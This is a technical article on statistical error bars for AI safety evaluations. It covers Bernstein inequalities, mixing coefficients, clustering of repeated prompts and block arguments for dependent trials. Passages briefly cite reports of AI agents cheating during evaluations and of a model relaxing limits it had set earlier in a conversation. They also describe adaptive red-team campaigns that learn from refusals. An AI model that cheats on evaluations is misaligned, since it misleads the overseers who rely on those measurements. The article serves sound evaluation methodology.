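# Concentration bounds for safety evaluations with dependent trials: mixing, Bernstein inequalities and effective sample size

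## What a measured failure rate estimates, and why dependence matters

A concentration inequality bounds the probability that an average of random quantities lands far from its expected value. Statisticians use such inequalities to work out how far off an estimate from a finite sample may be. The familiar ones assume that the observations are independent, meaning that knowing some outcomes doesn't help predict the others. Probabilists have extended them to sequences in which events far apart are nearly independent, a property called mixing.

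In a safety evaluation, evaluators run a language model many times on tasks where it could do something harmful or unwanted, and publish the share of runs in which it does. These trials can be dependent, because evaluators may run the same prompt twenty times, write fifty prompts from one template, or let an attacker learn from each refusal. Ten thousand such trials can hold much less information than ten thousand independent ones. Whether mixing theory gives valid error bars for them, or a simpler method does better, depends on how the trials depend on each other.

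### From trials to a rate

A trial is one scored attempt, with outcome 1 if the model fails and 0 otherwise. After n trials with k failures, the evaluator reports k/n as an estimate of the failure rate p, the expected share of trials that fail. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful single-turn requests was 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, over 16 policy areas and seven languages, so its estimated failure rate was 5.33%.

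Evaluators have to decide what counts as one trial. In its multi-turn tests, Anthropic grades each conversation as a whole, so a long exchange counts once. Similarly, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the share of trajectories (a model's full run of reasoning and actions on a task) in which the model tried to cheat. The institute's automated monitor also labels single actions, but a rate per action would have a different n, k and meaning.

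Dependence between trials makes the error bar on k/n unreliable but does not bias k/n itself. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent, so k/n is still right on average.

Error bars can be wide even when trials are assumed independent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 50 prompts for each combination of model, attack and task, and calculates the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only independence and outcomes between 0 and 1. The 95% interval is plus or minus 19 percentage points. By the same formula, narrowing it to plus or minus one point would take about 18,400 prompts. Hoeffding's inequality gives such wide intervals because it allows for the worst case, a model that fails half the time. Most safety failures are much rarer than that, so a bound that uses the variance can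 be tighter.

### Bernstein's inequality for independent trials

Sergei Bernstein published inequalities of this kind in the 1920s and 1930s. In the form that Hang, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes*, use as their starting point, the probability that the average of n independent observations misses its mean by at least ε in a given direction is at most

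$$\exp\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2s^2 + 2B\varepsilon/3}\right).$$

Here n is the number of observations and ε is the size of the estimation error. The variance of one observation, or any upper bound on it, is s²; for a 0/1 outcome the variance is p(1 − p). B is the farthest one observation can lie from its mean, which is at most 1 for a 0/1 outcome.

The proof is short and shows where independence is needed. Let h be an observation minus its mean, and let λ be a positive number. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the sum of the h's reaches nε is at most the expected value of exp(λ × sum), divided by exp(λnε). Because the trials are independent, the expected value of that exponential is a product of n factors, one per trial. Each factor is at most exp(λ²s² / (2(1 − λB/3))) as long as λB is below 3, and setting λ = ε/(s² + Bε/3) gives the bound. Without independence the product step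 fails, so every Bernstein inequality for dependent data needs a substitute for it.

With only the variance term 2s² in the denominator, the bound would have the shape of a normal distribution's tail. The range term 2Bε/3 loosens the bound to allow for observations that are usually tiny but occasionally large, as when failures are rare and the data are mostly zeros with an occasional 1. The two terms are equal when ε = 3s²/B. For a failure rate of 1%, this is an error of about 3 percentage points, far larger than the errors that matter in a large evaluation. For a rate of 0.01%, it is about 0.03 percentage points, which is small enough that the range term is hard to ignore.

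Turning the inequality around gives an error bar. With probability at least 1 − δ, the miss in the given direction is smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2B\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

The variance part shrinks as 1/√n and the range part as 1/n, so for independent trials the range part soon becomes small by comparison. It matters again when a proof for dependent data groups neighbouring trials into blocks and treats each block as a single observation, because B then grows with the block length.

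### When nothing fails

Evaluators often see no failures at all. The variance estimated from the data is then zero, and putting zero into Bernstein's formula as if it were the true variance leaves only the range part, about 2/n at 95% confidence, which is too low. A direct argument works better. If the failure rate is p, then n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p for which this probability is still 5% is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. (Bernstein's inequality with p(1 − p) kept in place of s² gives about 8/n, which is valid but wasteful.)

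The statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised the 3/n rule in medicine in 1983. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with these records ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

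The same arithmetic applies to AI benchmarks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, a benchmark of that size would produce no failures 59.4% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

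*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) objects to the rule on Bayesian grounds. It warns that an upper bound chosen to be conservative can backfire when someone uses it in a further prediction or decision, and it recommends a full posterior distribution built on what is already known about the event. That seems right for decisions. The objection matters less when the bound is only meant to show which failure rates the data have not ruled out, though 3/n is still an upper limit and a poor estimate of the rate itself.

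### A worked example: 500 prompts, 20 runs each

Suppose an evaluator runs each of 500 prompts 20 times, starting afresh every time, for a total of 10,000 trials. The results file lists the trials by prompt, so the first 20 rows belong to the first prompt, the next 20 to the second, and so on.

In version A the model fails 100 times, so the estimated failure rate is 1%. The intraclass correlation, meaning the correlation between two trials of the same prompt, is 0.5. Ten prompts that fail in about half of their runs and 490 that never fail would give very nearly this correlation.

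In version B there are no failures.

If an analyst treats all 10,000 trials as independent, the upper bounds on the failure rate are reassuringly low. For version A, with the variance taken as known at 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 and B = 1, Bernstein's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.25%, of which the range term contributes only 0.01 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, which does not use the variance, gives a much looser bound of 2.2%. For version B, the zero-failure bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

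The arithmetic is correct, but in version A ten prompts may be producing all 100 failures, and it is odd for the bound to be the same as if the failures had come from 100 different prompts.

### Where the dependence comes from

Repeated runs of one task are the clearest case of dependence. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) has the same design as the example, with 20 runs per prompt under varying random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). For the model Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority verdict of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time. This is consistent with strong correlation within prompts, but agreement would also be high if nearly every run of every prompt ended in a refusal. Agent tests also repeat tasks. The security company Gray Swan publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the share of runs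 in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each variant runs five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Analysts disagree about how to count such runs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the task as its unit of analysis and calls its 2,705 trajectories repeated observations, not independent samples. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) repeatedly samples identical or nearly identical prompts and models the failures as independent events.

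Trials on different prompts can also be dependent if the prompts have something in common. Kaur points out that benchmark authors write prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families, so a model that fails on one prompt in a family will probably fail on the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in capability tests, where several questions refer to one passage of text or one question appears in many languages. In Anthropic's newest test of influence operations, the 160 different conversations come from only 16 scenarios, with ten conversations each. Statisticians call a group of trials that share something in this way a cluster.

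Turns of one conversation depend on each other more directly, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. Anthropic's reviewers saw Mythos 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. The next reply is then generated from a transcript that includes the relaxed limit. An agent's actions within one run depend on each other in the same way. This pattern most resembles a time series, the kind of data for which probabilists developed mixing conditions. Scoring the whole conversation as one trial removes the dependence between turns from the analysis but makes n much smaller.

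Attackers who react to earlier results create a harder problem. A human or automated red-teamer reads each refusal and changes the next probe accordingly, so the chance of failure changes during the attack depending on earlier outcomes. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each conditioned on the last, "has run one trial, not a hundred". The independent unit is the campaign, which is one complete attack from a fresh start with no shared state. Kaur considers counting the probes separately the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour.

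### Dependence is relative to the estimand

Whether the 20 runs of one prompt are independent depends on the estimand, the quantity that the evaluation is meant to estimate.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A failure rate can likewise refer to a particular set of 500 prompts or to all prompts of that kind.

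When the prompts are fixed, prompt i has its own failure rate pᵢ, and the estimand is the average of the 500 rates. Each run starts afresh, so the trials are independent given the prompts, although their failure rates differ. The bound of 1.25% for version A is therefore valid and somewhat conservative. For example, if ten prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, the average variance of a trial is about 0.005, not 0.0099. The 0.03% for version B also holds.

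Miller treats an eval's questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population". If the 500 prompts are treated this way, the rate pᵢ is itself random, because the evaluator could have drawn another prompt. Two runs of the same prompt share the same pᵢ, and their covariance equals the variance of pᵢ across the population. Dividing that covariance by p(1 − p) gives the intraclass correlation, which is 0.5 in version A. The trials are now heavily correlated, even though the model and the data haven't changed. Miller therefore warns against pooling repeated answers into one standard error as though they were separate draws. The design effect measures how much the clustering inflates the variance.

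In Version B, suppose that one prompt in 500 in the population always makes the model fail and the others never do. The failure rate is then 0.2%, nearly seven times the supposed upper bound of 0.03%. A random sample of 500 prompts would miss every failing prompt about 37% of the time, and running each sampled prompt 20 times, or even 20,000 times, would not reduce that chance.

The mistake can also go the other way. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, the common method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the population of questions it represents.

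Choosing the narrower estimand fixes the prompts, which removes the correlation that came from drawing them at random. Dependence remains where an earlier outcome changes a later one, as when the third reply in a conversation builds on the second or an attacker applies what they have just learned.

The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which Kaur re-examines, shows the problem with leaving the estimand unspecified. It reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. If prompts are the trials, the 95% interval for the failure rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card counts prompts rather than harmful responses. It reports that one of the four prompts produced harmful responses in about half of its samples, but it gives no total. Users receive individual responses,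 and the published figures are not enough to calculate the failure rate per response.

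## Mixing coefficients: how fading dependence is defined and whether it can be measured

The product step in the proof of Bernstein's inequality requires independent trials. Two events A and B are independent when P(A ∩ B), the probability that both happen, equals P(A)P(B). When each reply in a conversation builds on the last, this equation fails for neighbouring trials, but it may nearly hold for trials that are far apart. Mixing coefficients measure how badly it fails at each distance between trials.

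### Three coefficients

Put the trials in order and pick a gap k. Let A be any event that depends only on the trials up to some time t, for example that two of the last five failed. Let B be any event that depends only on the trials from time t + k onwards. The three coefficients are

$$\alpha(k) = \sup |P(A \cap B) - P(A)P(B)|$$

$$\beta(k) = \sup \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \sum_j |P(A_i \cap B_j) - P(A_i)P(B_j)|$$

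$$\varphi(k) = \sup |P(B \mid A) - P(B)|, \quad P(A) > 0.$$

The supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no value exceeds, across all times t and all such events. In β, the events A₁, A₂, … divide the possible pasts into finitely many non-overlapping cases, and the events B₁, B₂, … do the same for the futures.

α is the largest error in the probability of a joint event that can result from treating past and future as independent. β adds up these errors over all combinations of past and future events, which makes it the total variation distance between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if past and future were independent. φ is the most that knowing a past event occurred can change the probability of a future event.

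Bradley (2005), in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, gives the inequality that ranks them:

$$2\alpha(k) \le \beta(k) \le \varphi(k).$$

If we split the past into A and not-A and the future into B and not-B, all four terms of the double sum equal |P(A ∩ B) − P(A)P(B)|. Half their total is twice that value, so 2α is at most β. Hang and colleagues give an equivalent definition of β as the average, over all possible pasts, of the largest change that the past makes to the probability of any future event. φ uses the worst past instead of the average, so β is at most φ.

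α never exceeds 1/4, while β and φ can reach 1. A sequence is α-mixing if α(k) tends to zero as the gap grows, and likewise for β and φ. Every φ-mixing sequence is therefore β-mixing, and every β-mixing sequence is α-mixing, but neither statement holds in reverse. A theorem that assumes only α-mixing covers the most sequences.

φ also differs from the other two in depending on the direction of time. Murray Rosenblatt, who introduced α in 1956, constructed Markov chains (sequences in which the past affects the next step only through the current state) that are φ-mixing when read forwards but not when read backwards.

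### Stationarity, decay and m-dependence

A sequence is stationary if its joint probabilities stay the same when it is shifted in time, so trials 1 to 5 have the same joint distribution as trials 1,001 to 1,005. Stationarity is separate from independence. In the worked example with its 500 prompts fixed, the trials are independent and all three coefficients are zero, but the sequence is not stationary because the failure rate changes from prompt to prompt. *Bernstein inequality and moderate deviations under strong mixing conditions* (Merlevède, Peligrad and Rio, 2009) proves its inequality without assuming stationarity, but methods for estimating the coefficients usually require it.

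How fast the coefficients fall matters as much as whether they reach zero. Decay is geometric if α(k) is at most c·exp(−bk) for some positive constants b and c, so each further step multiplies the bound by the same factor. Hang and colleagues use a broader definition, with a power of k in the exponent. Decay is polynomial, or algebraic, if the coefficient falls like 1/k^r for some positive r. At a gap of k = 100, 0.9^k is about 0.00003, while 1/k is 0.01.

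Merlevède and colleagues show that if the observations have mean zero and never exceed M in absolute value, the variance of a sum of n of them is at most n(1 + 8Σα(k))M², where Σα(k) is the sum of the coefficients over all gaps k. This sum is finite if the coefficients decay geometrically. If they fall like 1/k or more slowly, the sum is infinite and the bound is useless.

The fastest possible decay is m-dependence, in which events more than m steps apart are exactly independent. If the evaluator draws the 500 prompts independently from a population, the results file in the worked example is 19-dependent, because it keeps the runs of each prompt together and rows at least 20 apart belong to different prompts. The file still isn't stationary, since rows 19 and 20 share a prompt but rows 20 and 21 do not.

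This 19-dependence comes from how the file is sorted. If the analyst shuffles the 10,000 rows, two runs of one prompt can land any distance apart, so rows more than 19 apart are no longer guaranteed to be independent, although the failure count and its true uncertainty don't change. Mixing coefficients describe trials in a particular order, and for separate runs that order may be arbitrary. If all the trials share a factor, such as one template behind every prompt, no ordering helps, because the factor's effect never fades with distance.

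### A chain of rare, persistent failures

The three coefficients can behave differently when failures are rare. Suppose, for example, that each trial copies the previous outcome with probability λ = 0.9 and otherwise draws a fresh outcome, which is a failure with probability 0.01. The overall failure rate is 1%. The next trial fails with probability 0.901 after a failure and 0.001 after a success, so failures come in runs of about ten, with about a thousand successes between runs.

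This is a stationary Markov chain, and for such chains Bradley shows that the coefficients at gap k depend only on a pair of states k steps apart. With two states there are four combinations to check. The probability that both trials fail is 0.01² + 0.0099 × 0.9^k, which differs from the independent value by 0.0099 × 0.9^k. The other three combinations differ from their independent values by the same amount. Therefore

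- α(k) = 0.0099 × 0.9^k
- β(k) = 0.0198 × 0.9^k, half the sum of the four differences
- φ(k) = 0.99 × 0.9^k, because the chance of a failure k steps after a failure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9^k.

| Gap k | α | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0089 | 0.0178 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.0069 | 0.345 |
| 50 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

All three coefficients fall at the same geometric rate, as they eventually must for any two-state chain of this kind, but φ is a hundred times as large as α. The coefficient first falls below 0.001 at a gap of 22 trials for α, 29 for β and 66 for φ.

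The coefficient α(1) can be small even when neighbouring trials are strongly dependent. In the rare-failure chain it is 0.0089, against a maximum of 0.25, yet the correlation between neighbours is 0.9. A similar chain that fails half the time would have the same α(1) if that correlation were just 0.036. In the rare-failure chain, α is small because failures are rare: it can't exceed p(1 − p), which is 0.0099, however strong the dependence. If λ were 1, every trial would repeat the first and 10,000 trials would hold the information of one, yet α would still be only 0.0099. Because α would stay at that value at every gap, its decay is more informative than its size.

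For such a chain, α(k) divided by p(1 − p) is a better measure of dependence and equals the correlation 0.9^k. φ needs no such correction because it already conditions on the rare event. This makes φ less misleading than α(k) here, but also much harder to estimate.

### Why flat autocorrelations prove little

Evaluators who suspect dependence in a log will probably compute its autocorrelations, the correlations between outcomes one step apart, two steps apart and so on. Even if these are all near zero, the mixing coefficients may not be small.

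Merlevède and colleagues write α in an equivalent form that shows why. Four times α(k) is the largest covariance between a function of the whole past and a function of everything from k steps later onward, when neither function exceeds 1 in absolute value. An autocorrelation uses only one pair of functions, the outcome now and the outcome k steps later. It therefore gives a lower limit on α(k), p(1 − p) times the absolute value of the correlation, but no upper limit.

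The difference can be large. Suppose a provider serves two versions of a model under one name. One version fails in 0.2% of trials and the other in 1.8%, and the provider switches between them at random, on average once every 100,000 trials. The long-run failure rate is 1%, and the correlation between neighbouring trials is only 0.0065. Yet α(1) is close to its maximum of 0.25, because we can nearly always tell from the past 1,500 trials which version is running (about 3 failures against 27), and the next 1,500 will almost certainly come from the same version. At a gap of 10,000 trials, α is still about 0.2. Failures are as rare here as in the two-state chain, so rarity does not make α small in general. It made α small in that chain because a single outcome contained all the information the past could give about the future.

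About nine in ten logs of 10,000 trials from this service contain no switch. The trials in such a log are independent, so its autocorrelations are close to zero. If the safer version was running, the log contains about 20 failures, and Bernstein's inequality for independent trials gives an upper bound of roughly 0.3% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the safer version but far below the service's long-run failure rate.

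The same example shows that no general test can establish from a log that α is small. Any procedure that certifies α as small when n trials are independent will do the same about 99% of the time for a service that switches once in 100n trials, because most logs of that length contain no switch and look independent. Yet α for that service is near its maximum. A longer log doesn't help, because switching can always be slower. The evaluator needs an assumption from outside the log about how slowly the process can change.

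### What can be estimated from one sequence

Statisticians have nevertheless proved that some of these coefficients can be estimated, and the proofs make clear which assumptions do the work.

McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011) estimate β from one stationary β-mixing sequence in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*. Since β involves an infinite past and an infinite future, they replace each with a block of d observations. They build one histogram of single blocks and another of pairs of blocks separated by the chosen gap. The estimate is half the total absolute difference between the pair histogram and the pair frequencies expected from the single-block histogram if the blocks were independent. For 0/1 outcomes, the histograms count patterns of failures and successes.

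If the sequence is a Markov process whose memory is no longer than d, the error of this estimate shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Otherwise d has to grow with the sample, and the theorem shows only that the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the sequence gets longer. The theorem gives no rate for that convergence. The number of possible patterns also grows quickly with block length. Blocks of ten trials have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible pairs of patterns, and nearly all of those pairs would be missing from a log of 10,000 trials with 100 failures.

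McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish's *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011), a shorter paper on the same estimator, does give an error bound for a finite sample. The proof cuts the data into 2μ blocks of length m, and the bound contains the term 4(μ − 1)β(m), so one must already know β to calculate how accurate the estimate of β is. The paper itself states that knowledge of the coefficients, which some results assume, "is *never* available."

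Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, give a stronger guarantee for a narrower class of processes. They compute a confidence interval for the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until a chain's starting state has little effect on its current state. The interval is computed from the data, without prior knowledge of the chain's parameters. The chain must have finitely many states, be able to reach all of them, and be reversible, which means that it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. They also prove that, without further restrictions, no method can estimate the mixing time to within a constant factor until the data include each state, on average, a number of times proportional to the chain's relaxation time. The relaxation time, a closely related measure of how long dependence lasts, equals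 1/(1 − λ), or 10 trials, in the two-state example.

The two-state chain meets all these conditions, but even its relaxation time can be estimated only roughly. A log of 10,000 trials contains about 100 failures in about ten runs. With only ten run endings, the estimated rate at which runs end could be anywhere between about 4% and 16% per trial, so the relaxation time could be anywhere from 6 to 25 trials. This estimate also assumes that the outcome itself is the state. In a conversation, the state is the whole transcript so far, which never repeats, so no state is seen often enough to estimate what follows it.

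Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, make the weakest assumptions. They require the sequence to be stationary and ergodic, so that averages over a single run converge to the true expected values as the run gets longer. A provider that picks a version by coin flip and keeps it forever violates this. Under these conditions they construct a consistent estimate of the sum of all the α coefficients, and another for β. If the true sum is infinite, the estimate grows without limit. Estimating an individual coefficient, or testing whether the coefficients stay below a given decay curve, also requires the sum to be finite.

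This is an impressive result about infinite sequences, and it doesn't contradict the argument from slow switching. For any fixed switching rate the estimate eventually comes out right, but how long that takes depends on the rate, which nobody knows. (McDonald and colleagues make a similar point about theories that assume only ergodicity: one is then "effectively in an n=1 situation", no matter how much data there is.)

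Khaleghi and Lugosi's error bound for finite samples has two problems. It is proportional to the unknown sum of the α coefficients, so it is circular in the same way as the earlier bound. It also contains a constant that grows doubly exponentially with the length of the window the estimator examines. For windows of just three trials, with one trial on each side of a skipped one, the constant is 8,192. For the two-state chain, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 6 million windows, when α itself is below 0.01. For windows of ten trials, the constant has 310 digits. Much of this size comes from the proof, which allows for an error in every possible event at once. The estimator may do far better in practice, but an evaluator who wants a guarantee has to use the bound.

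The definition of φ conditions on events whose probability may be arbitrarily small, and Khaleghi and Lugosi consider it unclear whether the sum of the φ coefficients can be consistently estimated at all. The difficulty is clear when failures are rare. In the two-state chain, φ measures only what happens after a failure, so a log without failures, as in version B of the worked example, contains no information about it.

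They also report that they could not verify some of the main claims in McDonald and colleagues' papers because of "a lack of precision in the presentation". Their own construction does not depend on those claims. The histogram method is still a sensible way to explore data, but its theorems are weaker support for a published error bar than their wording suggests.

Mirzaei, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Bernstein Inequality for Dependent Data in Hilbert Spaces and Applications*, call measuring mixing coefficients "unfeasible" for largely unknown processes and say that people set them "largely based on plausibility". They therefore design bounds in which the coefficients matter as little as possible.

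Knowledge of how the data arose is a better basis for claims about mixing. Bradley's survey includes the theorem that a stationary Markov chain with finitely many states mixes at least geometrically fast if it can reach every state from every other and has no fixed cycle. McDonald and colleagues point out that many standard time-series models also have known geometric rates, but the constants are usually unknown, so the theory gives the shape of the decay but not the numbers needed to compute an error bar. If an evaluation restarts the model for every trial, and the serving system really does keep the trials separate, the evaluator knows from the design which coefficients are exactly zero.

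### An estimate from reasoning traces

One recent paper on language models does quantify mixing. In *Constraint-Anchored Reasoning Traces*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) train image question-answering models to include short, checkable statements in their reasoning, such as the number of red objects. An automatic checker accepts or rejects each statement, and the model tries again after a rejection. This is meant to prevent "snowballing", in which one early error spoils every later step.

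Their main theorem assumes that the checks are independent and bounds the snowball rate at 0.14. To drop that assumption, they estimate a mixing coefficient from 1,000 questions, with about three statements per answer. They compare the probability of the next check's outcome given the earlier ones with its overall probability, and get a total variation distance of about 0.12. This raises the bound to 0.275.

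None of the theorems above supports the figure of 0.12, because they concern one long sequence and Cheng and colleagues have 1,000 short ones. Having many short sequences makes the problem easier, because three accept-or-reject outcomes have only eight combinations, and 1,000 separate answers are enough to estimate their probabilities fairly well without assuming stationarity or any rate of decay.

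The estimate also covers only the next outcome, whereas β covers all later outcomes together. The formula that the paper labels β is the definition of α, which is at most half as large, but the coupling argument in its proof requires the real β. The paper gives no error bar for 0.12, and an estimate from eight combinations and 1,000 answers could easily be off by a few hundredths. If the true value were 0.17, the bound would rise to 0.33. A second calculation, based on the largest correlation between consecutive checks (0.08), gives only a lower limit on the coefficient. That limit reaches the stated 0.04 only if the checker accepts half of the statements.

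Having many separate answers also makes the coefficient less necessary. Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as one trial and count how many snowball, which gives a rate of 0.14, plus or minus 0.02. That interval requires no assumption about dependence within an answer.

### Dependence from the serving system

Trials that each start from a fresh prompt may still share a server, which can make their running order matter.

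The simplest case is a silent update, where the provider changes the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the model's name. If this happens during an evaluation, the sequence is no longer stationary, and k/n estimates a weighted average of the failure rates before and after the update. If the system instead switches back and forth at random, as in the example above, the sequence can be stationary but still mix extremely slowly.

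Batching can create a subtler dependence between trials. Servers usually process requests from many users together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round the results of arithmetic, a different order can give a slightly different sum. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different word probabilities under light and heavy load, and any effect on failures can vary over hours as the load does. The effect is probably small for most prompts, but it could matter when the model is nearly evenly split between refusing and complying.

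Caching can do more damage to a repeated-run design. If a server or the evaluator's own software stores complete responses and returns them when the same prompt is sent again, 20 runs of a prompt are one run copied 20 times. Storing only the intermediate calculations for a prompt's opening words is much less worrying, since it should affect only speed and possibly rounding.

An evaluator can guard against some of this by requesting a fixed, dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and by saving the time and any version identifier with every response. At a temperature above zero, long responses should almost never match word for word, so many exact duplicates suggest caching. The evaluator can test for batching effects by sending the same prompts at quiet and busy times and comparing the word probabilities, if the provider reveals them.

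For drift over time, the order of the runs matters most. If the evaluator runs each prompt 20 times in a row, differences between prompts can look like changes over time. In version A, ten failing prompts would produce ten bursts of failures even on a stable server. It's better to make 20 passes through all 500 prompts. Every pass then contains the same prompts, so a change between passes can't come from the choice of prompts.

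This design also allows a permutation test. If nothing drifts and the runs are independent given the prompts, every order of a prompt's 20 outcomes is equally likely. The analyst shuffles the outcomes within each prompt many times and checks whether the real data look unusual by comparison. Suppose each of the ten failing prompts in version A fails in exactly ten of its runs. Without drift, the first ten runs of each prompt would together contain between about 43 and 57 of the 100 failures in 95% of shuffles. A count of 70 would be strong evidence that something changed. A count of 52 would rule out a large shift between the two halves, but it could miss a small shift, or a version that stayed in place for the whole evaluation and changed the next day. Of these checks, only repeating part of the evaluation on other days could detect that later change.

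Version B has no failures to shuffle, so the evaluator can instead run the same test on a quantity that varies from trial to trial, such as response length or the probability the model assigns to the first word of a refusal. These quantities can drift without any change in the failure rate, so a positive result calls for a closer look at the logs before anyone discards the data.

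## The block argument and bounds with explicit constants

Given a credible value for β at every gap, the usual way to get an error bar is to group the trials into blocks, treat well-separated blocks as independent, and add a correction for their remaining dependence to the probability of error. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, trace this idea to a 1927 paper by Bernstein. Yu (1994) gave it its modern form in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, by matching a dependent sequence with sequences of independent blocks and applying the classical theory to those. Dharmendra Modha and Elias Masry used this method to derive a Bernstein inequality in 1996. Mirzaei and colleagues prove a version for vectors with all constants explicit, and a failure rate is the one-dimensional case.

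### Cutting, replacing and recombining

The block argument splits a sequence of n = 2mτ trials into 2m consecutive blocks of τ trials each. The odd-numbered blocks form one set and the even-numbered blocks form the other. Within each set, τ trials separate each block from the next. With τ = 56, for example, the first two odd blocks are trials 1 to 56 and trials 113 to 168.

We next replace the odd blocks with independent copies. Each copy keeps the joint distribution of the 56 trials in its block, and so preserves their dependence. We need to know how much this replacement changes the probability of an event such as "the odd blocks together contain far too few failures".

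Because β is a total variation distance, making the past and future independent changes the probability of any event, including one that involves both, by at most β. Making the first odd block independent of all the later ones therefore changes the probability by at most β(τ). Making the second block independent of those after it changes the probability by at most β(τ) again. After m − 1 such steps, all m blocks are independent, and the probability has changed by at most (m − 1)β(τ).

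The coefficient α would not be enough for this step, because it bounds the error only for pairs of one past event and one future event, and a statement about the total over all blocks is not such a pair.

Once the blocks are independent, Bernstein's inequality applies to the m block sums. The same argument works for the even blocks. If the total error exceeds the sum of the two sets' limits, at least one set must have exceeded its own, so the two error probabilities add up. Giving each set half of some probability δ(τ) makes the overall error probability at most

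$$\delta = \delta(\tau) + 2(m-1)\beta(\tau).$$

For 95% confidence, an evaluator sets δ = 0.05, subtracts the penalty 2(m − 1)β(τ), and computes the error bar from the remainder, δ(τ). If the penalty is 0.05 or more, the blocks are too short for the bound to give an error bar.

Recombining the sets also widens the error bar, because each set contains only half the trials and the argument allows for both estimates to err in the same direction. Mirzaei and colleagues note that, for independent data, this makes the variance part of the error bar √2 times as wide as necessary and the range part twice as wide.

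### Three theorems

For observations that never exceed c in absolute value, all three of Mirzaei and colleagues' main inequalities have the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(X_t-\mathbb{E}X_t\right)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\tau V}{n}}\left(1+\sqrt{2\ell}\right)+\frac{K\tau c\,\ell}{n}.$$

They differ in the variance V, the logarithm ℓ and the constant K:

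| Theorem | V | ℓ | K | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true variance of a block's average, averaged over all blocks | ln(2/δ(τ)) | 8/3 | none |
| 2 | mean of the squared block averages in the data | ln(4/δ(τ)) | 32/3 | none |
| 3 | sample variance of the block averages, computed within each set and averaged | ln(4/δ(τ)) | 22 | stationary sequence, δ < 2/e |

Theorems 1 and 2 do not require stationarity. If the failure rate varies from trial to trial, they bound the distance between k/n and the average of the trials' failure rates.

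The formula above follows the proofs in the paper's appendix. The theorems as printed have √(1 + 2ℓ) where the proofs give 1 + √(2ℓ), and the second expression is about 28% larger when ℓ is 3.9. The printed version of Theorem 1 is still valid for an evaluator who only wants an upper limit on a single failure rate, because the extra 1 comes from bounding the length of a random vector and does not appear in the ordinary one-sided Bernstein inequality for numbers.

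For 0/1 outcomes c is 1, but in Theorems 1 and 3 we can subtract ½ from every outcome. This lowers c to ½, which halves the range part, and leaves the errors and variances unchanged. The same shift would make the bound in Theorem 2 much looser when failures are rare. V in that theorem measures how far the block averages lie from zero, and the shift would move most outcomes from 0 to −½.

### Why the block length matters more for the range

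The variance part contains the product τV, which in Theorem 1 is 1/τ times the variance of a block's sum. For independent trials, τV equals p(1 − p) for every block length. It is larger when neighbouring trials are positively correlated. As blocks get longer, τV approaches the long-run variance, which is the variance of one observation plus twice the sum of its covariances with later ones. Lengthening the blocks well beyond the range of the correlations therefore hardly changes the variance part, except through the logarithm.

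The range part is proportional to τ/n because all τ outcomes in a block could be failures at once, and Bernstein's inequality has to allow for a block sum that far from its mean.

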